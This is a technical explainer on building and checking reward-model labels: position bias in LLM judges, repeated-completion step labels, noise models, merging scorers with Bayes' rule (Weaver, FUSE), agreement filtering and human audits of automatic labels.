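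Judges helped most with mathematics, logic and Sudoku, and least with questions that depend on factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is far easier than solving it, but checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Which answer comes first

A judge can also choose between two answers to produce a preference pair. The order of the answers can affect the choice, which adds another source of error. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,000 pairs of written pieces, each already labelled with a preferred version. Claude saw every pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would favour the first piece half of the time, but Claude gave the first piece the higher score about 60% of the time.

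This means that the order decided the winner in at least a fifth of the pairs. Let u be the share of pairs in which whichever piece comes first wins, and suppose that the other pairs have the same winner in both orders. The first piece then wins in this share of all comparisons:

u + (1 − u)/2

This equals 0.6 when u is 0.2. If there were also pairs in which the second piece always won, u would have to be larger.

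Jia and colleagues kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs for which the judge chose the preferred piece in both orders. The bias may well be smaller in maths, where one answer can be plainly wrong, but running each comparison in both orders is an easy way to check.

### Agreement among the policy's own answers

A team with no answer key and no judge can treat the model's most common answer to each question as correct, but this risks rewarding a mistake that the model often repeats. Gupta and Joshi cite results by Liao and colleagues in which the most common answer was wrong for 26% of the MATH-500 problems and 73% of the problems in a 2024 competition.

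They also cite a result from Zuo and colleagues. At the start of one training run, only 37% of the most common answers were correct, yet 92% of the marks based on them were right. An invented example shows how this can happen. A policy gives 100 answers to a hard question. Five share the same wrong result, three are correct, and the other 92 are wrong in different ways. The method marks the five as correct and everything else as incorrect. With five false positives and three false negatives, 92% of the marks are right, even though every answer marked correct is wrong.

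### Scoring steps by finishing the solution many times

An answer key can also produce step labels without anyone reading the steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they cut a solution off after the step, had a language model finish it N times, and compared the N final answers with the key. They considered two kinds of label:

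soft label = number of completions that reach the correct answer / N

hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, with eight completions per step, and trained a reward model on the hard labels. When this model chose among 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a 70-billion-parameter policy, 44.5% of its choices were correct, compared with 40.4% for a reward model trained on whole-answer labels and 39.4% for a majority vote.

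To check the labels, Wang and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand. With four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the hand marks 86% of the time. More completions made the hard labels less accurate, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. If it does so 10% of the time, the chance that a wrong step gets a hard label of 1 is

1 − 0.9ᴺ

This is 34% with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with 16.

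Soft labels avoid this problem but share a more basic one, which is that they measure how often the model reaches the right answer from a step rather than whether the step is correct. A wrong step that the model recovers from 10% of the time gets an average soft label of 0.1, and so does a correct step in a problem so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time. A meaningless step can also get full marks, as answer D's 4 + 10 = 14 probably would.

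Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, make the general point that the method estimates whether a solution will end well, while a step label should record whether the step is correct. They compared reward models trained on step labels from three sources. One test was to find the first wrong step in a solution, with a score that combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. The other was to pick the best of eight answers:

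| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step | Picking the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated completion | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, even with less than a third of the data. The judge and repeated completion can be compared more fairly with each other, because both were used to label the same solutions, while the human labels came from a different dataset.

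The order reverses in the last column. Best-of-eight selection is scored only on final answers, so a reward model isn't penalized for approving solutions like D. The differences in that column are also small, and a plain majority vote did slightly better than all three, at 66.2%. A team that tested its labels only this way could conclude that repeated completion was the best source of labels.

The method also takes a lot of computation. At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from an earlier method, OmegaPRM, which looks only for the first wrong step. It tests a step in the middle of the solution, then repeats this in the earlier or later half, depending on the result. Ten steps take about four tests, or 32 completions.

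Later work is more cautious about the labels. *SCAN* (2025) treats them as noisy data to be cleaned before training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that skips the separate labelling of steps and derives step rewards from marks on whole answers.

### What a reward model learns from wrong labels

A reward model trained on imperfect labels can still rank answers correctly, provided that the errors are of the right kind. Consider all the answers that look alike to the reward model, and let p be the share of them that are correct. Such an answer can get the label 1 in two ways. Either it is correct and the scorer accepts it, which has probability p(1 − b), or it is wrong and the scorer accepts it anyway, which has probability (1 − p)a. Adding these gives

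P(label = 1) = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

A well-trained reward model learns to give each answer its average label as a score. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.20, that score is 0.05 + 0.75p, so an answer with a 90% chance of being correct gets 0.725 and one with a 10% chance gets 0.125. The answer more likely to be correct gets the higher score as long as a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, the labels give no information about correctness, and if it is greater than 1, the ranking is reversed.

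The scores are no longer calibrated, however. In this example no score can rise above 0.80 or fall below 0.05, and an answer with an even chance of being correct gets 0.425. A team that knows a and b can recover the true probability from a score q:

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Noise also slows learning. The gap between the two answers has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.6, and the labels vary more around their averages, so the team would need about three times as many labels to be equally confident that one type of answer is better than the other.

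Gupta and Joshi give the same formula for rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse when such noise only slows a policy's learning and when it makes the policy worse.

All of this assumes that a and b are the same for every answer. Gupta and Joshi call errors *random* if they depend only on whether the answer is correct, and *systematic* if they also depend on something else, such as its format. Most of the errors described above are systematic. Checkers make errors on punctuation, ordinary language and large numbers, and judges make errors on solutions that resemble their own.

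Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers whatever their style. It rejects 5% of correct answers that give a plain number, but 60% of those that write the result in words. The reward model can see the style, so it learns a separate average for each:

| Style of answer | True chance of being correct | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 50% | 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| In words | 90% | 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.365 |

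The reward model now gives the higher score to the answer that is more likely to be wrong. More labels from the same checker won't help, because they will only reinforce this ranking.

Errors that depend on the topic do less damage to best-of-N selection. All the candidates answer the same question, so they share the same a and b, and the errors don't change their order. These errors cause trouble when a system compares scores across questions, for instance to decide when to try again. If a checker accepts 47% of correct science answers and no wrong ones, even an answer that is certain to be correct gets a score of 0.47. A system that tries again whenever the score is below 0.5 would never accept a science answer.

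### Why hard problems get worse labels

The same scorer produces much less reliable labels on hard problems, even if its error rates don't change. Let s be the base rate, the share of sampled answers that are in fact correct. Then

precision = (1 − b)s / [(1 − b)s + a(1 − s)]

Take a scorer that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones:

| Base rate | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are wrong |
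|---|---|---|
| 95% | over 99% | 33% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | over 99% |

In the last row, 100 of the 10,000 answers are correct, and the scorer accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 5% of the 9,900 wrong answers, which is 495, so only 90 of the 585 accepted answers are correct. On very easy problems, by contrast, two-thirds of the rejected answers are correct.

The scorer's errors weaken the case for drawing more samples on hard problems. If 1% of the policy's answers are correct, 100 samples will contain one correct answer on average, but the scorer will also accept about five wrong ones. Most of the answers labeled correct in the reward model's training data would then be convincing mistakes.

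To reach 90% precision at a 1% base rate, the scorer could accept only one in 1,000 wrong answers. The answer checker in the MATH-500 comparison accepted no wrong answers, so it might meet this standard for final answers. The language model in the same comparison accepted a third of the wrong answers. With its error rates and a 1% base rate, only about one in 40 of the answers it accepted would be correct.

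The error rates also rise on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, in which judges without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. If the scorer in the table also missed 49% of correct answers at a 1% base rate, its precision would fall from 15% to 9%. A team that measures a and b once, on a mixture of problems, will therefore overestimate the quality of its labels on the hardest ones.

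## Combining several scores into one label

Scorers fail in different ways. Answer checkers reject correct answers with unexpected wording, while judges accept wrong answers that look convincing. A team can therefore run several scorers on each answer and combine their scores into one label.

### Merging verdicts

Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are correct, and a team has three scorers:

| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
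|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 80% | 2% |
| Judge 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Judge 2 | 85% | 25% |

The team could label an answer correct if all three scorers accept it, if at least two do, or if any of them does. If the scorers make their mistakes independently, the rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
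| All must accept | 61% | 0.15% | 99.6% |
| Majority vote | 94% | 8% | 88% |
| Any may accept | 99.7% | 49% | 58% |

If every scorer must accept an answer, a wrong answer gets through only when all of them make a mistake, which almost never happens. But one scorer's mistake is enough to reject a correct answer, so this rule loses 39% of correct answers. If only one scorer needs to accept, one mistake is enough to let a wrong answer through.

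Requiring all three scorers to accept an answer is most useful on hard problems, where correct answers are so rare that even a low false-positive rate can let through more wrong answers than correct ones. If only 1% of answers were correct and the error rates stayed the same, 80% of the answers accepted by all three scorers would be correct, compared with 10% of those accepted by a majority.

Labeling an answer correct if any scorer accepts it works well when the scorers almost never accept a wrong answer, as with two answer checkers that fail on different formats. The common practice of sending a checker's rejections to a judge applies the same rule. It recovers correct answers that the checker missed, but it also adds the judge's false positives.

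*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali et al., 2026) used a majority vote to label reasoning steps for biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. Three of the votes came from Qwen3-32B, which judged each step under three different prompts. The others came from smaller Qwen3 models that tried to finish the solution from that step. The team trained one reward model on the merged labels and another on the labels from a single judge prompt, then had each choose among eight answers. Training on the merged labels gave an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 68.5%, compared with 66.9% for the single prompt. The gain might have been larger with more varied scorers, since all the votes came from one family of models.

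### Merging graded scores

Many scorers return a number instead of a verdict. Averaging the numbers lets a high score make up for a low one, but multiplying them does not. If three scorers give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all give another answer 0.5, the first answer has the higher average (0.63 against 0.50) but the lower product (0.08 against 0.125). Multiplying therefore works much like requiring every scorer to accept the answer. In a weighted average, the team gives more weight to the more reliable scorers.

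A team faces the same choice when it combines step scores into one score for the whole answer. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply them, because one wrong step spoils a solution. But a reward model trained on repeated completion predicts the chance that the solution will end correctly from that point. Suppose such a model gives the three steps of a correct solution 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. The scores rise because the problem gets easier as the solution proceeds. The last score already reflects the whole solution, but the product is only 0.18, because it still counts difficulties that the solution has overcome.

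Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for reward models trained on labels from repeated completion, while the product or the lowest score worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judge. They also found that in four public step-scoring models, the lowest step score, which largely determines the product, fell on the final step in more than 40% of answers. That step usually states the final answer, so the scores often depended more on the result than on the reasoning.

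### Weighing each verdict by its reliability

A majority vote counts every scorer equally, although a verdict from a careful scorer is better evidence than one from a lenient scorer. Bayes' rule takes the difference into account. Suppose the answer checker in the example rejects an answer and both judges accept it. A majority vote labels it correct. To find the probability that it really is correct, the team compares how often correct and wrong answers get this combination of verdicts:

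correct: 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.0612

wrong: 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.0441

P(correct) = 0.0612 / (0.0612 + 0.0441) = 0.58

The first number in each product is the share of answers that are correct or wrong. The others are the chances that the checker rejects such an answer, Judge 1 accepts it, and Judge 2 accepts it.

With these three scorers, Bayes' rule favours "correct" in exactly the cases where a majority does, so rounding its probabilities to the nearest label would give the same labels as a majority vote. Keeping the probabilities lets the team see which labels to trust. An answer that all three scorers accept has a 99.6% chance of being correct, while this one has a 58% chance, but the majority vote labels both "correct".

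The multiplication is valid only if the scorers' errors are independent. More precisely, among correct answers, one scorer's verdict must say nothing about another's, and the same must hold among wrong answers. Judges from the same model family are unlikely to meet this condition. In the extreme case, Judge 2 merely repeats Judge 1 and adds no evidence, so its verdict has to come out of the calculation:

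P(correct) = (0.4 × 0.20 × 0.90) / (0.4 × 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.29

The answer is now probably wrong, but a majority vote would still accept it because two identical judges always outvote the checker. The vote would match Judge 1's verdict every time, so it would accept 30% of wrong answers.

Asking one judge the same question many times has a similar weakness. In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging the verdicts removes the randomness in the judge's output but leaves its typical opinion, including its typical mistakes. They use this to explain why five verdicts from a strong scorer are usually no better than one for selecting answers.

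### Estimating accuracy without true labels

To use Bayes' rule, a team needs the base rate and each scorer's error rates. It could measure these rates on answers with known labels or estimate them from how often the scorers agree. If the scorers make independent mistakes, they agree more often than chance only because their scores all correlate with the correct label, so more accurate scorers agree more often.

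Let d be the share of correct answers that a scorer accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect scorer has a d of 1, and one that accepts answers at random has a d of 0. For two scorers, the covariance c₁₂ measures how much more often they accept the same answer than chance would predict:

c₁₂ = P(both accept) − P(scorer 1 accepts) × P(scorer 2 accepts)

If their errors are independent and the base rate is s, then

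c₁₂ = s(1 − s) d₁ d₂

With a third scorer, there are three such equations, and combining them eliminates d₂ and d₃:

c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃ = s(1 − s) d₁²

In the example, the covariance is 0.112 between the checker and either judge, and 0.086 between the two judges. For the checker, the left side is 0.112 × 0.112 / 0.086 = 0.146. Dividing by 0.4 × 0.6 and taking the square root gives a d of 0.78, which matches the checker's true rates of 80% and 2%. The team can then separate those rates by using the share of all answers that the checker accepts, 33.2%:

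correct answers accepted = 0.332 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.80

wrong answers accepted = 0.332 − 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.02

This calculation assumed that the base rate was known. A team can estimate it from a small labelled sample or, as Lee and colleagues do, from how often groups of three scorers agree. The team also has to assume that most of its scorers are better than chance, because scorers that are always wrong agree with one another as often as scorers that are always right.

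Shared errors can badly distort the estimates. If Judge 2 copies Judge 1, the covariance between them rises to 0.248. The formula then gives both judges a d of 1.02, which is higher than a perfect scorer's, and lowers the checker's from 0.78 to 0.46. Because the formula counts all agreement as evidence of accuracy, scorers that copy each other get the most weight.

### What weighting adds to a plain average

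Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver on this idea and tested it with 33 reward models and judges. It works in four steps:

1. Rescale each scorer's output to lie between 0 and 1, then turn it into a verdict by accepting everything above a threshold. A small labelled sample, about 1% of the questions, helps to set the thresholds.
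2. Drop scorers that accept almost everything or almost nothing, unless the base rate makes that plausible.
3. Estimate the error rates of the remaining scorers from their pairwise agreement, taking the base rate from the labelled sample.
4. Merge the verdicts with Bayes' rule.

The team sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and picked the one with the highest probability. They reported an average accuracy of 87.7% across four benchmarks. A majority vote among the answers reached 72.2%, and a plain average of the scores from ten reward models ranked highly on a public leaderboard reached 69.1%.

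Lee and colleagues reran Weaver's code and corrected several of the published figures. They also compared it with a plain average of all the scorers, which turned out to be much better than the average of ten. Averaging their results over the same four benchmarks gives:

| How the answer is chosen | True labels used | 70B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the answers | none | 72.1% | 57.3% |
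| Plain average of all scorers | none | 83.0% | 65.5% |
| Weaver | 5% of questions | 86.2% | 68.7% |
| FUSE | none | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5% of questions | 87.6% | 67.4% |
| Perfect choice | all | 91.9% | 97.4% |

Weaver's advantage over a plain average is therefore about three points, far less than the original comparison suggested. Most of the improvement over a majority vote comes from simply having many scorers.

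Preparing the scores also matters. In the original experiments, Weaver averaged 79.4% when it kept every scorer and 85.2% when it dropped those with extreme acceptance rates. A threshold of 0.5 for every scorer gave 79.0%, while thresholds set on 1% of the questions gave 84.5%.

Error rates also vary with question difficulty, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried estimating them separately for easier and harder questions. This helped little or not at all with the 70-billion-parameter policy, where five difficulty groups gave worse results than one. It helped with the 8-billion-parameter policy, whose scorers were less consistent. But the team used the true labels to sort the questions by difficulty, so a team without those labels could not sort them the same way.

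FUSE works without any true labels. Lee and colleagues started from a classical method from Jaffe and colleagues (2015), which estimates scorers' error rates from their agreement with each other and uses those rates to weight their votes. On Weaver's data, the classical method did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings, probably because the scorers' errors were far from independent. Even among only correct answers, or only wrong ones, some reward models' scores rose and fell together while others moved in opposite directions.

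FUSE reduces this problem by choosing the thresholds differently. Let c₁₂₃ be the covariance of three scorers' verdicts taken together. If their errors are independent, then

c₁₂₃ / c₁₂ = (1 − 2s) d₃

The right side depends only on scorer 3 and the base rate, so the ratio should stay the same whichever two scorers are paired with it. FUSE looks for thresholds that make these ratios vary as little as possible. It then applies Bayes' rule to every group of three scorers, averages the resulting probabilities, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to them. The method requires errors to be independent only within each group of three, a weaker condition than independence among all 33 scorers.

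FUSE matched Weaver overall and did better when the questions were varied. In a test that mixed five sets of questions, with answers from the smaller policy, FUSE reached 64.4%, a plain average 63.0% and Weaver 60.1%. When all the labelled questions came from a single set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver fell to 58.4%, while the other two did slightly better than before. Error rates measured on one kind of question evidently transfer poorly to others, and FUSE can avoid this problem by estimating error rates separately for each question.

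Weighting adds little when the scorers are similar. On 123 olympiad problems, nine scorers had about the same accuracy and nearly independent errors. A plain average and FUSE both reached 63.8%, and every method that used true labels did worse. Weighting also can't make up for scorers that are inaccurate on the subject. One test used 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, and each question had at least one correct answer to choose from. Picking an answer at random gave 52.1%, a plain average gave 51.4%, and FUSE gave 54.3%, about 14 more questions than random choice.

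A plain average is a sensible starting point. Weighting the scores is most likely to help when the scorers differ widely in quality. A team with a few thousand true labels for similar questions may do just as well with ordinary logistic regression.

### Training one small model on the merged score

Running 33 scorers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 396-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's merged probability from the question and the answer. The result is a reward model trained on combined labels, almost none of which required a true label.

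The small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy. It cut the computation for scoring by 99.97%, and the total computation, including writing the answers, by about 97%. The team trained it on 80% of the questions in a benchmark and tested it on the other 20%, so the result shows that a small model can learn the merged score for familiar kinds of questions. Lee and colleagues warn that a fixed model like this may do worse when the questions change.

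### Keeping only the examples on which scorers agree

A team that has more answers than it needs can discard those on which the scorers disagree. In the three-scorer example, all three agree on 56% of the answers. On those answers, 0.4% of the labels are wrong, compared with 7% when a majority vote labels every answer.

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of filter to the 860,000 solutions whose steps they had labelled with both repeated completion and a judge. They kept only the solutions where the two methods agreed on the first error, which were about 40% of the total. A reward model trained on these was much better at finding wrong steps than one trained on all the repeated-completion labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter did not reduce the labelling work, because both methods had to label every solution first.

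The team then used the filter to build a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They tested it on solutions like answer D, which reach the right result by wrong reasoning. It located the error in 54% of them, compared with 38% for a model of the same size trained on human labels. There were also more filtered labels than human labels, which may explain part of the difference.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, used consistency to check preference pairs. Their reward model first writes criteria for a good answer to the question, then scores each answer against them from 0 to 10. They began with a public collection of about 80,000 pairs and narrowed it in stages:

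1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored both answers in each pair several times. The team kept the 29,000 pairs for which it gave the preferred answer the higher score at most 60% of the time.
2. They sampled about 12,000 of these, balanced across types of task.
3. A much larger model, Qwen3-Max, wrote three sets of criteria for each question and scored each answer three times under every set. This gives nine comparisons between the two answers per set of criteria, or 27 in all.
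4. For the first stage of training, in which the reward model imitates written evaluations, they kept a pair only if the preferred answer won all 27 comparisons. They also dropped pairs whose scores varied too much, which left about 2,200.
5. For reinforcement learning, they required only that the preferred answer win all nine comparisons under at least one set of criteria. About 5,700 pairs met this looser test.

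The requirement to win all 27 comparisons rejects many correctly labelled pairs. If each comparison came out right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only a quarter of these pairs would pass. More would pass in practice because the comparisons share scores. The looser test suits reinforcement learning because that stage uses only the preference labels, while the first stage copies the evaluations themselves, so those must be accurate.

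The procedure also selects for difficulty before it selects for agreement. The final set contains only pairs that the small model often got wrong and the large model could get right. A filter based on agreement alone would have favoured pairs that were easy for both models.

### What filtering removes

Scorers disagree most on hard cases, so an agreement filter discards a larger share of them. Suppose two scorers have the same accuracy on a certain kind of answer and make independent mistakes. A filter that keeps only the answers they agree on has these effects:

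| Accuracy of each scorer | Answers kept | Kept labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 58% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% | 16% |

If the original set has equal numbers of answers in the first two rows, the easier kind will make up 61% of the filtered set. The labels improve for both kinds, but the reward model is trained on fewer of the harder answers, which are the most important for it to learn.

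The last row is worse because the filter makes its labels less accurate. Scorers that are usually wrong about some kind of answer will agree on the wrong label more often than on the right one. This can happen with convincing mistakes that most judges accept, or with correct answers in a format that most checkers reject. Shared errors have the same effect as low accuracy, since scorers that make the same mistake will agree on it.

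Chan and colleagues provide some evidence on which examples are worth keeping. They sorted 4.2 million reasoning steps by whether the scorers agreed about each step and whether they tended to agree about the 20 steps most similar to it. The second measure shows whether a step belongs to a kind that is generally easy to judge. In one version, the researchers counted steps as similar only if the steps also concerned similar genes.

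Reward models trained only on steps with both kinds of agreement, about 62% of the total, did nearly as well as those trained on all steps. But adding steps on which the scorers disagreed, although they agreed about similar steps, improved results on a cell type absent from the training data.

The team also tried choosing whole solutions so that steps with high and low agreement were about equally represented. The reward model scored 64.5% when trained on 100,000 solutions chosen this way, compared with 64.0% when trained on all 351,000. The smaller set, which deliberately kept many disputed steps, gave about the same accuracy with less than a third of the data.

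On a different task, linking genetic variants to disease, even the least reliable steps, those with neither kind of agreement, were useful. Adding them to the steps with both kinds gave the highest accuracy of any combination tested, 85.5% or 86.2% depending on how the team measured similarity between genes. Chan and colleagues suggest that some of these less reliable steps are correct but hard to judge. This is only weak evidence for keeping the noisiest labels, because the test had fewer than 300 questions and other comparisons reversed when the similarity measure changed.

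If a team filters disputed answers out of the test set as well as the training set, the reward model will look more accurate than it is, because the remaining test cases are the easy ones. The team can avoid this by testing on unfiltered answers and having people label the disputed ones. It should also compare the difficulty of its training problems before and after filtering.

### Hard labels or probabilities

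A team can keep doubtful answers instead of discarding them, and label each with the probability that it is correct, called a soft label. In the three-scorer example, suppose the checker rejects 1,000 answers that both judges accept. About 580 of them are correct. A majority vote labels all 1,000 as correct, including the roughly 420 that are wrong, and a reward model that can distinguish these answers from others will learn to score them near 1. With a soft label of 0.58, it will learn to score them near 0.58, which matches the fraction that are correct.

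This works only if the probability is accurate. If the second judge is a copy of the first, the label should be 0.29 instead of 0.58. Even then, the soft label does less damage than a hard label of 1.

Zhang and colleagues found that hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Their soft labels, though, came from repeated completion and so did not measure whether a step was correct. Results got worse as the team required more completions to succeed before counting a step as correct. The best rule marked a step wrong only if all eight completions failed.

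Their explanation is that many correct steps get soft labels below 1, which makes it harder for the reward model to tell correct steps from wrong ones. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate. A step from which half of all completions would succeed can easily get a label of 0.25 or 0.75 by chance. These results are a reason to avoid soft labels that estimate the wrong quantity, but not a reason to avoid a well-estimated probability that the answer or step is correct.

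FUSE uses a compromise between hard and soft labels when it fits its final combination of scores. If p is the estimated probability that an answer is correct, the answer counts towards "correct" or "wrong", whichever is likelier, with a weight of

|2p − 1|

An answer with a probability of 0.996 gets a weight of 0.99, while one with 0.58 gets only 0.16. Doubtful answers stay in the data, but about six of them together have the same weight as one on which all three scorers agree.

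## What human checks catch and what they miss

To weight a scorer, correct its scores or set a soft label, a team has to know how often the scorer is wrong. It can estimate this from how often its scorers agree, but shared mistakes distort the estimate. Finding those takes labels from outside the group of scorers, which usually means labels from people. People can read only a small fraction of the answers, so teams reserve them for four jobs:

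- labelling a *gold set*, a small set of examples that people label under a strict procedure so that the team can test other labels against it
- settling disagreements between scorers
- auditing automatic labels by checking a random sample of them
- checking factual claims against sources

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a scorer marks 60% of a policy's answers correct. The team draws random samples of the accepted and the rejected answers, and people check both. They find that 90% of the accepted answers are correct, and so are 5% of the rejected ones. The true share of correct answers is then

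0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.56

so the scorer's own figure is four points too high. The audit also gives the scorer's error rates. Out of every 100 answers:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 54 | 6 |
| Rejected | 2 | 38 |

The scorer accepts 6 of the 44 wrong answers (a false-positive rate of 13.6%) and rejects 2 of the 56 correct ones (a false-negative rate of 3.6%).

These figures are only as precise as the number of checks allows. If people check n random answers and find an error rate of e, the 95% margin is about

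± 1.96 √(e(1 − e) / n)

If 200 checks show an error rate of 10%, the true rate is probably between about 6% and 14%. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks.

Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately gives a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. If the team checks 120 accepted answers and 80 rejected ones, it knows the overall share of correct answers, 56%, to within 3.7 points. If it ignored the scorer's marks and counted the correct answers in a random 200, the margin would be 6.9 points.

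Confirming that errors are rare takes far more checks. A scorer for very hard problems may have to accept no more than one in 1,000 wrong answers. To confirm such a rate, people would have to identify about 3,000 wrong answers and find that the scorer had accepted none of them. With fewer, a scorer that exceeded the limit could easily pass by luck.

A team that has people settle disagreements between scorers still needs an audit. The three scorers in the earlier example disagreed on 44% of the answers. If people labelled all of those, the team would still know nothing about errors in the other 56%, where all three scorers may have made the same mistake. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that checking mainly the answers in which a model expresses low confidence under-represents its confident errors.

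Confidence can still help to organise an audit. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, after grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points if each group got checks in proportion to its size. It was off by 4.6 points if every group got the same number, because the few large groups that held most of the answers were checked too little. Equal numbers were therefore worse than a plain random sample of 200, which would be off by about 2.8 points.

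### Correcting estimates and labels

A team can reuse an audit when it samples a new batch of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If the scorer marks a share m of the new answers correct, the estimated base rate is

s = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

This is the same formula that recovers a true probability from a reward model's score. In the example, it gives (0.60 − 0.136) / (1 − 0.136 − 0.036) ≈ 0.56 again.

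The advantage appears when the policy changes. Suppose the policy improves until 80% of its answers are correct. If the scorer's error rates stay the same, it accepts about 80% of the answers, and the formula correctly returns 80%. If the team instead assumed that 90% of accepted answers and 5% of rejected ones were still correct, it would estimate 73%. Those two percentages depend on the base rate, so they became inaccurate when the policy improved.

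Without correction, a weak judge can hide much of an improvement. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It overstates a policy's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. With this judge, a real improvement of 10 points is measured as 6.

The formula assumes that a and b stay the same, but they often get worse on harder problems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the audited answers and the new ones can introduce a bias that the paper's diagnostic checks would not detect. Small audits also make the corrected estimates unstable.

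Using a judge also doesn't always save human work. Choi and colleagues paired eight models as judges and policies in 56 combinations and compared two ways to estimate a policy's accuracy. People could check its answers directly, or measure the judge's error rates and let the judge mark the answers. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, and never did on a test with images. These comparisons favored the judge by assuming the best possible split of the human labels and unlimited free judging.

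Some of the judges that failed this test looked accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would be right about 80% of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A team avoids this risk if it uses the judge's marks only to divide the answers into groups and checks a fair share of each group.

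An audit can also correct labels on answers that nobody checked. In the first example, the team would label every accepted answer 0.90 and every rejected one 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. This calibrates the reward model's scores but doesn't change their order, because it shrinks every difference by the same proportion.

To repair the order, the team has to audit different kinds of answer separately. Take the earlier checker that rejected 60% of correct answers written in words. Separate audits of the two styles would find:

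| Style of answer | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are correct | Average corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 95% | 5% | 0.50 |
| In words | 99% | 85% | 0.90 |

The averages now match the true chances of being correct, so a reward model trained on these labels would rank the two styles correctly. But each group needs its own checks, and the team has to suspect that style matters before it can divide the answers by style.

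### Rating answers against their sources

These checks treat the human verdict as the truth, so their results depend heavily on what the team asks people to decide. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, DeepMind's GopherCite. The system sends a question to Google Search, reads the results and writes an answer with a word-for-word quote from one of the pages. Raters can check the answer more quickly because they only have to read a short passage instead of researching the question.

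Raters saw two answers to each question and judged whether each was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply, and *supported*, meaning the quote was enough to show that the whole answer was true. They also chose the answer they preferred. The team told them not to search for anything themselves. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 33,000 comparisons, most of them from these raters and the rest adapted from a fact-checking dataset.

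On a set of factual questions, raters found 50% of the policy's single answers both plausible and supported. This rose to 80% when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers. The system could also decline to answer when the best score was low. When it declined a little under a third of the questions, raters found 90% of its remaining answers plausible and supported.

But a supported answer can be false. Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but other raters who compared the answers with trusted ones found only 22% both truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters marked the answer as supported.

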